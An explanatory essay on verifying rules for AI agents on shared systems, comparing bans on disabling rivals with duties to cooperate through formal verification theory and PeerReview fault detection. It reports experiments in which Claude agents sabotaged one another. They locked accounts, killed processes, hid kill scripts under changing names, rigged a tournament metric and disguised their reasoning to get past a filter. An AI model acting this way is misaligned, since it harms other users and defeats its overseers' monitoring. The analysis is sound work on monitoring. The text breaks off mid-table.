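# Verifying Bans on Disabling Other AI Agents versus Verifying Duties to Cooperate

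## The two kinds of rule and what it means to verify them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next step, without a person approving each move. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) defines it more briefly as a model autonomously using tools in a loop. Many agents now share servers, codebases and markets, where they can interfere with one another. Whoever runs a shared system can respond with two kinds of rule: bans on disabling other agents, and duties to cooperate and bargain fairly. Neither kind is much use unless someone can tell whether the agents obey, and a common view is that the bans are easier to check.

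*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, describes an experiment in which both kinds of rule would have applied. The researchers started three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held a backend, the server side of an application, written in Python. Each copy had instructions to migrate that backend to another programming language, and no two copies had the same language. The conflict came entirely from these instructions. If the backend moved to Rust, it could not move to TypeScript, so at most one agent could finish its job. None of the copies knew at the start that the others existed. Each episode ran for four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes per model. The set-up is artificial, but Anthropic based it on behaviour it had seen in real deployments.

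All the models Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and they turned to sabotage. Agents disabled the Unix accounts their rivals used to work on the server, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes, and deployed malicious code that appeared to belong to another agent. One agent, running on Opus 4.6, planned to have its Rust backend report itself as "typescript" so that the TypeScript agent's watchdog program would mistake it for that agent's own backend. Another, running on Opus 4.8, disguised its kill script as a system health monitor and gave it a new random name at every deployment, which kept rivals from finding and stopping it by name.

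Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended by force when one agent locked the others out, by passivity when all but one refused to take further part, and in a truce when all three agreed on a resolution, such as standing down. Some episodes never settled. With the model Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

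The 98% figure is a weaker sign of restraint than it seems. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and then undid the lockout before the agents made peace. Someone who checked the server only at the end of such a run would find a truce, and would have to read the account logs to learn that one agent had earlier disabled the others.

The truces varied. In many, the agents left apologies in commit messages (the notes attached to code changes), removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead agreed to a tournament in which they would build the application in each language and compare performance, with the winner keeping the codebase. In one of these, the agent with the Rust instructions had proposed this "bake-off" after reasoning that Rust would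 probably win. It called the idea self-serving but principled, and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but still favour Rust. In its reasoning, it also warned itself against being seen as "metric shopping". The other two agents accepted the result and gave up what their users had asked for. The bake-off disabled no agent and all three consented to it, but whether it was fair to the losers depends on how one agent chose the measures.

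### Bans, duties, acts and outcomes

Disabling another agent means taking away some or all of its ability to act, for instance by killing its processes, locking its account or revoking its permissions. A rule against this is a prohibition, or ban, because it forbids an agent to do something. A duty of performance requires an agent to do or achieve something, such as sharing data or reaching a fair deal. The distinction is much older than language-model agents. *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, a set of guidelines by Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum for building rules into software platforms, separates restrictive norms, which permit or forbid, from impositive norms, which oblige an agent to act or to reach some state.

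The same guidelines separate norms about actions from norms about states of affairs, a distinction that matters at least as much for verification. An act-based rule defines a breach as a listed act or omission, whatever its consequences, while an outcome-based rule defines a breach by how well or badly others end up. Bans and duties can each take either form, as these examples for the shared server show.

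| | Act-based | Outcome-based |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Do not lock another agent's account | Do not leave another agent worse off |
| Duty of performance | Post a notice in the shared repository before deploying | Reach a fair settlement with the other agents |

The ban on locking accounts differs from the duty to settle fairly in two ways. If the ban turns out to be easier to check, that may be because it is a ban or because it names an act.

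*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that help each other in ways their designers did not intend, describes two rules that differ in what it takes to verify them. Both restrict what agents may do, so both are bans in the relevant sense. The "task-scope law" confines every agent's direct changes to its own assigned task. Checking it requires only a list of who changed what and a list of assignments. The looser rule lets an agent help outside its task when a check certifies that the action harms nobody except possibly the agent being helped. This rule protects third parties only if the check is sound, meaning that it never passes an action that would hurt one of them, and that requires predicting the action's consequences. The paper presents the looser rule as an idealised principle, and its experiments did not test it.

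Outcome-based bans can also prohibit acceptable conduct. If the rule on Anthropic's server had been "do not stop another agent from completing its task", every agent that finished its migration would have broken it, including one that won an honest tournament. The ban on locking accounts is too narrow, because it misses an agent that wrecks a rival's work by a method it doesn't list. An agent can also comply with every ban on disabling others without cooperating, by giving up and withdrawing.

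The same logical notation can express both bans and duties. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (2023) sets out a formal language for contracts between two parties, with separate symbols for what a party must do, must not do and may do. The language models collaborative actions, which succeed only if both parties take part, in the same way as non-interference, where one party may not obstruct the other's action. It keeps a separate trace for each party (a trace is the recorded sequence of events in one run of a system) and reads the traces as a pair, which makes it possible to locate interference. So if bans are easier to verify, the difference has to come from the evidence that agents leave behind or from how vague the particular rule is.

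### Four tasks inside verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes verification as checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules. A slightly more demanding definition is useful for agents on a shared system, where verification means establishing whether an agent kept a rule, with evidence good enough to convince a third party. This involves four tasks: detecting a breach, attributing it to an agent, proving it to an outsider, and assuring everyone else when no breach has occurred. The same rule can make some of these tasks easy and others hard.

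To detect breaches of a ban, Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues propose that a platform keep a blacklist of actions, with an alarm that alerts an enforcing agent whenever one of them is about to start, is running or has finished. The alarm works only for actions that the platform's designers have defined in advance. Locking an account is easy to define. A script that kills processes while posing as a health monitor is harder to define, since legitimate maintenance tools kill processes too. Duties need a different mechanism because a breach is something that failed to happen. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues warn that deadlines need continuous checking, which takes a lot of computation when there are many of them, and suggest a central clock that sends a signal when a deadline passes. The clock sends no signal for a duty without a deadline. Computer scientists have names for the underlying difference.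 They call a rule a safety property if every breach shows in some finite stretch of the trace, and a guarantee property if every fulfilment does.

Attribution can fail even when the damage is obvious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports an unplanned case from the company's internal use. Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems, and a faulty set-up sometimes started several of them in one working directory, where they shared files and a cap on requests. Many killed the agents they were competing with, and some hid behind false process names or launched decoys. Some agents noticed that their processes were being killed but wrongly blamed an automatic filter that they believed scanned their reasoning for keywords, and they began to disguise their vocabulary to get past it. An investigator who relied on those agents' reports would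 have blamed the filter instead of the other agents.

Attributing responsibility for a missing benefit is also difficult, because several agents may each have been able to supply it, or none may have been able to alone. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) says that an agent bears legal responsibility if its action breaks the law, and counterfactual responsibility if it could have prevented the bad outcome by a safe action but did not. The paper calls a set of laws "gap-free" if every prohibited outcome leaves at least one agent responsible in either sense. In its running example, about the death of fish, having no law leaves a gap because the fish may die even though no single agent had an action that would have saved them. A truce among three agents is somewhat similar, because if it never comes about, it may be that no single agent could have brought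 it about.

Proving to a third party what an agent did is harder than knowing it privately. Anthropic's researchers had written all the instructions and could read the agents' reasoning. A customer whose migration failed would have the server's logs and perhaps the agents' own accounts. At least one Mythos Preview agent observed that it had root access (unrestricted control of a machine), and whoever has root can usually edit the logs. Confessions help, and the experiment produced some. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a daemon is a background program). Agents would probably stop writing such notes if a penalty followed. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues assume that an institution can neither see nor control the inner state of outside agents. Under that assumption, nobody could prove the Rust agent's motive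 for choosing its yardstick.

No single event can show that a rule was never broken. Anthropic listed what its monitoring had found, then wrote that the monitoring "did not surface" any overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. That careful wording is right, because the monitoring covered most but not all internal traffic, and an automated pipeline did the reading. Anthropic also had another model, Mythos Preview, review a near-final draft of the alignment assessment. The review noted that claims about what testing had not found stayed within the limits of the testing methods. The pipeline found one case of agents killing each other's processes, but nobody can work out from that case how many others it missed.

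### Which kind is easier to verify?

The argument for bans is that there are fairly few ways to disable an agent on a given server, so a rule can list them. Each leaves damage that the victim has strong reason to report, and a checker can determine whether an account is locked without a theory of fairness. Verifying a duty to bargain fairly, by contrast, requires a standard for fair deals, and verifying a duty to cooperate requires a way to tell welcome cooperation from unwelcome cooperation. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes OpenAI agents that set up a hidden message board and coordinated a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents cooperated very well, but their cooperation was unwelcome. Anderson expects developers to struggle to get cooperation without also getting collusion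 or conflict.

Lakin and davidad (2024), in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, address the related problem of specifying such rules. Davidad, the pen name of a researcher working on a safety plan called the Open Agency Architecture, wants to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. The two agree that locating and protecting the boundaries around people might be feasible and would capture much, though not all, of what "safety" ought to mean. Their claim is about specifying rules to protect humans rather than checking rules for software agents, but it bears on verification because a rule must be specified before anyone can check it.

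The same exchange includes cases where it is hard to tell whether a boundary has been violated. A surgeon cuts into a patient's body with the patient's consent, but a guard that checked only for blades cutting skin would stop the operation. One reader asked how much of a toxin violates someone's boundary, and whether the carbon dioxide in one's breath or a little alcohol counts. The same problem arises on shared servers. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managing job queues on a system with limited bandwidth flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million job requests, even though no agent had locked anyone out.

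*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) goes further and rejects the general claim that following rules is computationally simple. On its account, "do no harm" looks short only because applying it relies so heavily on police, courts and citizens' moral sense. The paper grants that rules can take much less computation to apply when their authority rests on enactment alone, so that the text decides a case regardless of its purpose. A list of forbidden commands is close to this kind of rule, while a ban on harming other agents is far from it.

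The opposing view is that bans are harder to verify than duties to cooperate, because complying with a ban produces no direct evidence. The agent can offer its records, but it must then persuade people that they are complete. An agent that owed a dataset can hand it over and keep the receipt as proof, and it has an interest in doing so.

The same problem arises on a larger scale in work on international agreements. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of large computing clusters comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses, including in hidden data centres. A performed duty can usually be declared, but a breach of a ban normally goes undeclared, so verifying a ban requires a search for hidden activity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which deals with bans on unauthorised AI development and data centres,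 finds that a state's own remote monitoring can detect large facilities and unusual energy use but is of limited use against violations in software or determined concealment. Locking out another agent is a violation in software, and the agents in Anthropic's experiment concealed things without anyone suggesting it. The comparison applies only partly, because the operator of a shared server has far better access than a foreign government.

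*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) makes a broader argument that validating the rules governing an agent's conduct would require a successful and complete model of the world, so good behaviour cannot be absolutely guaranteed. Because this argument concerns guaranteeing results in advance, it counts against any outcome-based rule, including duties, but has much less force against checking the logs for a listed command.

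The argument from delivery works for datasets, where delivery is the whole duty. The bake-off also ended with something delivered, an agreement that all three agents accepted, but that agreement is poor evidence that the bargaining was fair.

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues rank norms by how hard they are to check, and their examples do not consistently support either view. The easiest norms involve conditions that a platform can test at any moment, such as whether a user has the access level that an action requires. Others need some extra bookkeeping. For example, the platform can check a buyer's duty to bid at least once before leaving an auction by keeping a yes-or-no flag for each buyer. Some checks use so many resources that the platform should run them at night or at random, and some need a human with outside information, such as checking the duty to correct false entries in a register.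 The hardest norms concern conduct that the system cannot observe at all, such as a secret message between auctioneers. They also mention a ban that is difficult to apply: a police officer should not hold more private information than an investigation needs. They point out that the officer complies until there is a violation, and that the difficulty is determining when one has occurred.

Deciding between the two views requires knowing which breaches and which fulfilments a complete trace could settle in principle. Because real traces are incomplete, it also matters whether an outsider can be convinced that an agent sent a forbidden command, and that it never sent a required one. Harm and benefit both need a baseline, an account of what would have happened otherwise. Who supplies it, and can an agent skew it in its own favour, as the Rust agent did with its performance measure? Is there any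 standard of fair bargaining that two honest checkers would apply with the same result? How much of bans' apparent advantage would remain against agents that disguise their processes or slowly crowd out their rivals? If checkers sometimes convict innocent agents, under which kind of rule would those mistakes do less harm?

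## Which rules a record of behaviour can settle

Suppose the operator of a shared server has a perfect log, with every event in the right order and attributed to the right agent. Real logs are worse, but the assumption is useful because if the operator still can't tell whether an agent kept a rule, better logging won't help, and someone has to reword the rule.

### Traces and verdicts

Computer scientists usually model a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, treating a run that stops as one that repeats its last state for ever. A rule is then the set of runs that keep it. An observer sees only a finite opening part of a run, called a prefix. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) sets out the three verdicts that a prefix allows: "true" if every possible continuation keeps the rule, "false" if every possible continuation breaks it, and "unknown"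 otherwise. No later event can overturn a verdict of "true" or "false".

Leslie Lamport described safety and liveness informally in 1977 and later gave the first formal definition of safety. Alpern and Schneider formally defined liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985). In the formulas below, Fin is the set of finite traces, Inf is the set of infinite traces, P is the set of runs that follow the rule, and uw is the trace u followed by the trace w.

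A safety property forbids a "bad thing" that nothing can repair once it has happened. Every run that breaks the rule has a finite prefix after which all continuations break it:

∀t ∈ Inf: t ∉ P ⇒ ∃ prefix u ∈ Fin of t, ∀w ∈ Inf: uw ∉ P

A guarantee property is the mirror image. Every run that keeps the rule has a finite prefix after which all continuations keep it:

∀t ∈ P: ∃ prefix u ∈ Fin of t, ∀w ∈ Inf: uw ∈ P

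A liveness property requires a "good thing" that always remains possible. Whatever has happened so far, some continuation keeps the rule:

∀u ∈ Fin: ∃w ∈ Inf: uw ∈ P

So no finite record can prove a breach of a liveness property. A finite record can prove compliance with only some liveness properties.

Monitorability is about whether it is worth watching a run at all. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, works with a common definition, on which a rule is monitorable if a final verdict always remains possible after finitely many more events:

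∀u ∈ Fin: ∃v ∈ Fin: (∀w ∈ Inf: uvw ∈ P) or (∀w ∈ Inf: uvw ∉ P)

This is a weak requirement, since the verdict may never come. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) note that the field has no generally accepted definition of monitorability. They treat it as a spectrum, where the less a monitor has to guarantee, the more rules count as monitorable. At the strict end, Amjad and colleagues prove that the rules for which every run gets a final verdict in finite time are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties.

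### Five rules and one log

Consider five rules for an agent A that shares a server with an agent B:

- Never revoke another agent's access.
- Share the file some day.
- Share the file within 60 seconds of a request.
- Keep sharing the file for ever, meaning that A must release new versions again and again, with no limit on the gaps between them.
- Leave the other agent no worse off than if you were absent.

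Here is a short invented log to try them on.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A and B both have access |
| 10 s | B requests the file |
| 45 s | A shares the file |
| 200 s | B requests the newest version |
| 261 s | The clock ticks, and A has not responded |
| 300 s | A revokes B's access |

At 10 seconds, no rule has a final verdict. When A shares the file at 45 seconds, it fulfils the duty to share some day, and nothing it does later can change that. It also meets the deadline for B's first request, but the verdict on the 60-second rule stays open because B can ask again. B asks again, and by 261 seconds A has broken that rule. At 300 seconds A breaks the ban on revoking access. Restoring access a minute later would not undo the breach, just as the agents in Anthropic's experiment that locked out their rivals did not undo theirs by making peace afterwards.

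The end of the log still doesn't settle whether A has kept the duty to keep sharing. A will have broken the rule if it never shares again, and kept it if it resumes and continues forever. The log also doesn't show how B would have fared on a server without A. The table gives the verdicts for records in general, with an extra row for a deadline that applies to only one request.

| Rule | Can a finite record prove breach? | Can a finite record prove compliance? | Class |
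|---|---|---|---|
| Never revoke another agent's access | Yes | No | Safety |
| Share the file some day | No | Yes | Guarantee, and also liveness |
| Share it within 60 seconds of every request | Yes | No | Safety |
| Share it within 60 seconds of one request already made | Yes | Yes | Safety and guarantee |
| Keep sharing new versions for ever | No | No | Liveness, not monitorable |
| Leave the other agent no worse off than if you were absent | No | No | Not a property of single runs |

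A small change in wording can move a rule from one row to another. If "keep sharing" means the file must stay open to B at every moment, then closing it even briefly breaks the rule, so the rule is a safety property even though it is still a duty.

The duty to keep sharing resembles an example from Amjad and colleagues, the rule that every request must eventually get an answer. After any finite record, the rule can still be broken, if later requests are never answered, or kept, if answers continue for ever. The verdict is always "unknown", so they conclude that no monitor will ever be useful for this rule. A standing duty to respond is therefore harder to verify than a duty to share one file once, even though neither has a deadline.

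### Why bans and duties mirror each other

A record can prove a breach of an open-ended ban but can never finally confirm compliance. For a one-off duty without a deadline, a record can confirm compliance but never prove a breach. Bauer states the general relation that the same prefixes of a record prove a breach of a rule and fulfilment of its negation. Suppose one platform forbids A ever to share a file and another requires A to share it some day. The log entry "A shared the file" proves a breach on the first platform and compliance on the second, and it is equally hard to find in both cases.

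By this logic, bans make it easier to detect breaches, while one-off duties make it easier to assure everyone that an agent has complied. Verification involves both tasks, so the logic gives bans no general advantage.

An operator who can't wait for a final verdict could use provisional ones. Amjad and colleagues describe a variant of the logic that replaces "unknown" with "presumably true" or "presumably false", depending on whether the rule would be satisfied if the run ended now. A is presumably compliant with the ban on revoking access at the start, but presumably in breach of the duty to share some day until it shares. These verdicts can change as the log grows and aren't guaranteed to be right.

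Adding a deadline to a duty makes it refutable, meaning that a record of behaviour can prove a breach. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the example of access to a shared resource. A rule that nobody waits for ever is not a safety property, because access could always come later, but a rule that sets a maximum wait is one, because a single longer wait proves a breach. A limit on the average is a weaker substitute. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) consider a service agreement that requires the mean response time across all runs of a system to stay below one second. However slow the observed runs were, further runs with many quick responses could bring the mean down, so no finite set of observations can refute the agreement, whereas one slow response could refute a cap on each response time.

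A log must also continue past a deadline to show that an agent missed it. If B asks for the file and the log ends 30 seconds later, the log contains no breach of the 60-second rule. Aceto and colleagues prove that if a run may end at any moment, no monitor can settle every run correctly, except for trivial rules that every run keeps or every run breaks. An operator who wants to enforce the 60-second rule therefore needs a clock that writes to the log even when the agents are silent.

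If everyone knows in advance when a run will end, that end serves as a deadline for any action an agent is required to take. Anthropic's episodes lasted four hours, after which anyone with a complete log could determine whether an agent had ever revoked another's access and whether it had ever shared a given file. Most production servers have no scheduled end.

Knowledge about the system can also settle a question that the log alone cannot. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives an example in which a run contains either one error or one harmless event, after which neither can occur. An observer who knows this and sees the harmless event can conclude that no error will ever happen. Similarly, an operator of a shared server who has permanently removed A's power to revoke access can declare the ban kept, provided that A had not already broken it. An operator can also conclude that A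 will never fulfil a duty to share a file some day if A deletes the only copy before sharing it.

Many practical rules combine the two kinds. Alpern and Schneider prove that every rule about single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a rule might require A to keep B's access open until A hands over a file, and to hand it over eventually. The safety part forbids A from closing the access before the handover, and the liveness part requires the handover itself. We can prove from a log that A closed the access too early, but not that A will never hand over the file.

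"Cooperate and don't sabotage" probably has a form that Aceto and colleagues discuss, in which failure never occurs and success eventually comes. A record can expose sabotage, but if an agent merely stalls, the verdict stays "unknown" however long the stalling lasts. Aceto and colleagues report that a rule of this form is monitorable under one well-known definition but not under several others. The disagreement matters in practice because a monitor for such a rule will catch some breaches and never catch the rest.

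### Rules that compare two runs

The no-worse-off rule is unverifiable for a different reason, which is that a log doesn't show what B would have finished without A. Suppose B finished half its jobs while A was also using the queue. If A had been absent, one server might have given A's slots to B, while another might have left them idle. The logs from the two servers can be identical even though A left B worse off only on the first.

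Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a precise form to a closely related idea, noninterference. They were working on computer security, where the commands of one group of users should often have no effect on what another group can see. Their test is to delete all of the first group's commands and check whether the second group's view changes. Write view(w, u) for what user u sees after the command sequence w, and w∖G for that sequence without the commands of group G. Then G does not interfere with group H if

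view(w, u) = view(w∖G, u) for every command sequence w and every user u in H

Deletion leaves the other agents' commands unchanged. But AI agents react to one another, so B would probably have issued different commands if A had been absent. Working out which ones is a problem of causal inference.

Clarkson and Schneider explain why no set of acceptable traces can express noninterference. The rule allows a trace only if the system can also produce a second trace, the one without the deleted commands. They call this wider type of rule a hyperproperty. An ordinary rule is a set of traces, and a system follows the rule if all its traces belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's whole set of possible traces is one of those sets.

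An observer who can restart the system can gather more evidence. Clarkson and Schneider define the "bad thing" as a finite set of finite traces, and call a rule k-safety if k traces are always enough to show a breach. If the commands fully determine what a server does, two runs can prove interference by showing that B sees different things with and without A's commands. Clarkson and Schneider also prove that checking a k-safety rule on one system is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on k copies run side by side. An operator could in principle run a second copy of the server without A's commands and compare what B sees in each.

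Anthropic's researchers could restart their server as often as they liked, but a customer whose migration failed last Tuesday can't recreate that day's conditions. Language-model agents also vary from run to run, so a difference between two runs may be due to chance. The no-worse-off rule also needs a fixed date for comparing outcomes. Without one, B's loss at any given moment may not be final, because A might compensate B later.

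The wording of a ban affects how easily a platform can check it. Under Goguen and Meseguer's definition, a single log can't prove a breach of "Do not interfere with other agents", because the definition compares runs. That makes this ban harder to check than the duty to share a file within 60 seconds, even though it sounds only slightly broader than "do not revoke another agent's access" and people expect bans to be easier to check than duties.

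Strict noninterference would also forbid useful conduct. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of commands that create, change or delete a file. If those commands do not interfere with a user, and the file did not exist at the start, that user will always be told that it doesn't exist. A platform that applied this to A and B would forbid A to share a new file with B, even though three of the five rules require such sharing. The definition can be limited to certain commands, such as those that manage accounts. The no-worse-off wording also avoids the problem, by permitting changes that help B, but it still needs the second run.

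### What a monitor can enforce

Operators often want to prevent breaches as well as find them. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has access to only one run, has no information about future steps, and must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that these limits allow it to enforce only safety properties. A simple monitor can enforce the ban on revoking access by halting any agent that attempts a revocation and letting all other commands through.

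Halting can't enforce every safety property, however. If a monitor halts A, B's 60 seconds still run out. Schneider points out that halting works if the limit counts execution steps instead of seconds, because the count stops when the program does. Halting A would then satisfy the rule, but B still wouldn't get its file. A record can therefore show that A missed a deadline set in seconds, even though a monitor can't enforce that deadline by halting A.

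A monitor that can only halt programs can partly enforce a duty. In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, once a customer has paid, the monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service. The seller can still do nothing, however, and the monitor cannot make it deliver. Halting never breaks a safety property, such as a ban on disabling other agents, because cutting behaviour short adds no bad event. A monitor could therefore enforce every such ban by halting all agents at the start, but this would also prevent them from doing any work.

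A monitor can enforce more rules if it can also suppress an agent's actions and insert actions on its behalf. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), required such a monitor to make everything visible to the outside world obey the rule, and to leave the meaning of runs that already obey it unchanged. They found that these monitors can enforce every safety property, some liveness properties and some rules that are neither. The monitor holds back actions until together they obey the rule, then releases them.

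No finite record can settle whether an agent keeps the standing duty to answer every request. A monitor that can hold back actions can still enforce this duty, at least where one answer clears all pending requests. It holds back each request, and everything after it, until the answer arrives. If no answer comes, the request never appears in the visible record, so that record satisfies the rule even though the agent that asked never gets an answer.

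A platform can sometimes enforce a duty by inserting the required action, such as sharing a file itself if it has a copy. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) sorts actions into those that a monitor can both insert and suppress, only insert, only suppress, or only observe. For example, a monitor can block an email, but it can't pretend to send one, wait for the reply and then take the email back. It also can't insert an action that needs a secret key it doesn't have. By the same logic, a platform could release A's file to B, but it could hardly make a sincere offer in a negotiation on A's behalf.

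Even a monitor that can insert and suppress actions can't enforce a rule about how several runs relate, because, as Ligatti and colleagues note, it has access only to individual runs. Schneider observes that mechanisms meant to stop information flow, which also depends on comparing runs, enforce a stricter rule that implies the intended one. An operator could do the same with interference by banning every command through which A might affect B. A log can show whether A obeyed this stricter ban, but the ban will also block many harmless actions.

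### What the monitor has to see

All of these verdicts assume that the monitor detects every relevant event. Schneider's monitors need correct and complete input, and the program they observe must be unable to alter them. Completeness is hard to achieve even for a rule about a named act. Schneider gives the example of a ban on sending messages after reading a file. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the definition of "send" has to include them all. "Revoke access" has the same problem. Changing a password, deleting a key and killing the login process could each shut B out, and a monitor that recognises only the official revocation command will miss all three.

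When the monitor sees only some events, even a safety property can become impossible to check. Bollig describes a system in which an error never leaves a visible sign, so runs with and without the error look the same to the observer. In another, every error eventually produces a visible signal, but the delay has no upper limit, so the observer can never infer from the absence of a signal that no error has occurred.

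Both of Schneider's requirements could have failed in Anthropic's experiment. A monitor could have missed the agents' disguised kill scripts, and at least one agent had root access that would have let it alter a monitor on its own machine.

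## Proving a forbidden act and suspecting a missing one

On many shared systems nobody has a perfect log. Each agent has its own records and the messages it received, and some agents may lie about both. Engineers faced this problem long before language-model agents existed, in distributed systems where computers owned by different organisations cooperate by sending messages over a network. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that lets such computers check one another. If a computer sends a forbidden message, the system produces proof that an outsider can verify, but if a computer ignores a message it should have answered, the system can only raise a suspicion. This difference is probably the strongest technical support for the view that bans are easier to verify than duties.

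### How PeerReview catches a forbidden message

PeerReview calls each participant a node. A node is correct if it follows its protocol and faulty if it doesn't. In the paper's example, every node has 10 units of some resource, such as storage space, to lend. One node, the client, asks another, the server, for k units by sending REQUEST_k. If the server has k units free, it must reply GRANT_k. Otherwise, it holds the request until it has enough. The client sends RELEASE_k when it has finished.

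Suppose A and C both borrow from B, which has 10 units to lend. If B grants 5 units to A and then 8 to C before A has released any, it has promised 13 units. This is a commission fault, because B sent a message that a correct node would never send. If B has all 10 units free and ignores A's request, it commits an omission fault, because it failed to send a message that a correct node would have sent. The protocol therefore bans over-lending and also requires B to lend when it has enough units free.

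Neither A nor C can spot the over-lending alone, since each grant looks normal to the node that receives it. PeerReview combines the evidence from both nodes as follows.

1. **Signatures.** Each node has a cryptographic key tied to its identity. It signs what it sends, so B can't later deny either grant.
2. **Tamper-evident logs.** Each node logs every message it sends or receives. It also computes a hash for each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. With H for the hash function, ‖ for joining data together, and s, t and c for an entry's sequence number, type and content, the hash of entry k is h_k = H(h_{k−1} ‖ s_k ‖ t_k ‖ H(c_k)). Because each hash includes the previous one, it covers the whole log up to that point. B attaches a signed hash to every message and every acknowledgement, so it can't alter an old entry without contradicting a hash it has already signed.
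3. **Witnesses.** Each node has a small set of other nodes as its witnesses. A and C forward B's signed hashes to B's witnesses, who ask B for the log entries that connect them. B could keep one log for A and a second for C, but then no single log would match all the hashes it had signed.
4. **Replay.** The witnesses run a reference copy of B's software, feed it the inputs in B's log and compare the outputs. A correct server that had already lent 5 units would have held back C's request for 8. B's log contains a grant instead, and B's signature on that log completes the proof.

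PeerReview then marks B as "exposed". Any other node can check the evidence for itself, so it doesn't need to trust A, C or the witnesses.

### Why silence leads only to suspicion

If B ignores A's request, A passes the request to B's witnesses, who forward it to B. If B still doesn't acknowledge it, the witnesses mark B as "suspected". They can't expose B as faulty, because the network may have lost or delayed the message, or B may be slow. B clears itself by responding. Haeberlen and colleagues designed the system so that correct nodes never expose another correct node or suspect one indefinitely.

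Correct nodes that suspect B can still refuse to deal with it until it responds. But suspicion may not last, because nodes eventually delete old log entries, perhaps after some months, and a suspected node may then regain its standing. An exposed node stays exposed, because the proof against it remains valid without the rest of the log.

A trusted central observer wouldn't remove this difference. Haeberlen and colleagues first describe a simplified system in which a trusted intermediary relays every message, so all correct nodes see the same messages in the same order. Even in that system, a missing message justifies only suspicion, as does a failure to perform any duty that has no deadline.

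PeerReview can nevertheless turn some broken duties into provable breaches. If B acknowledges A's request and then carries on without granting it, replaying B's log will prove the breach, because the reference copy sends a grant at that point and the log has none. B can avoid proof only by ignoring the request or refusing to hand over its log. Whoever writes a duty for agents can use this by requiring them to sign an acknowledgement of each request before doing anything else.

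The acknowledgements also help nodes that perform their duties. When A delivers a file, the recipient's signed acknowledgement proves the delivery. If the recipient pretends it never received the file, A can send it through the recipient's witnesses, and suspicion then falls on the recipient.

### Four classes of fault

In *The Fault Detection Problem*, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov (2009) worked out which faults any system of this kind could detect. They imagine some correct nodes pooling all their evidence about a set of suspects. This evidence consists of positive facts, about messages a node sent or received, and negative facts, about messages it did not. They prove that every fault falls into exactly one of four classes.

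| Class | What the correct nodes can infer | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-observable | Nothing, because the evidence fits a run in which every node was correct | No |
| Ambiguous | Some node is faulty, but the evidence fits a run in which all the suspects were correct | No |
| Omission | At least one suspect is faulty, but the inference needs negative facts | Yes |
| Commission | At least one suspect is faulty, and positive facts alone show it | Yes |

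The lending example can produce a non-observable fault. Suppose C borrows from B a second time without releasing its first loan, and B keeps quiet about it. A sees only correct messages, so it has no reason to suspect a fault.

Some faults are ambiguous. Suppose nodes F and H must each send D a number between 1 and 10, and D must send the sum to K. If K receives 23, F may have sent 18 and H 5, in which case F broke the rule. But F may also have sent 7 and H 5, in which case D reported the wrong sum. From the 23 alone, K can't determine whether D is faulty, only that at least one of the three nodes is.

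The proof that nobody can detect the first two classes compares two runs that look identical to the correct nodes. In one run a suspect is faulty, and in the other all the suspects are correct. To detect the fault, the nodes would have to accuse a suspect in the first run and clear it in the second, using the same information.

Omission faults are "detectable" only in a weak sense. If the message never comes, the nodes' suspicion eventually becomes permanent, but they can't tell when it has.

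### The cost in messages

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov also calculated how many messages correct nodes must send, in the worst case, for each message of the original protocol. N is the number of nodes, and f is the largest number that may be faulty.

Catching commission faults requires sending each message to its recipient and to a fixed group of f + 1 observers, for a total of f + 2 messages. At least one observer is correct and can compare any two messages that might conflict.

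Detecting omission faults takes more messages because an observer who learns of a message can't trust the sender to have delivered it. The observer has to get the message from the sender, forward it to the recipient and receive a confirmation. With f + 1 observers, the total is 1 + 3(f + 1) = 3f + 4 messages.

The gap widens if all correct nodes must agree on whom they accuse. Agreement adds no message overhead for commission faults, since one proof is enough to convince every node permanently. A suspicion of omission, however, may have to be withdrawn whenever a late message arrives. In the worst case this happens after every message, and the nodes must keep updating one another, which raises the message overhead to (N − 1)².

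| Fault to detect | Cost per original message | With N = 10 and f = 5 |
|---|---|---|
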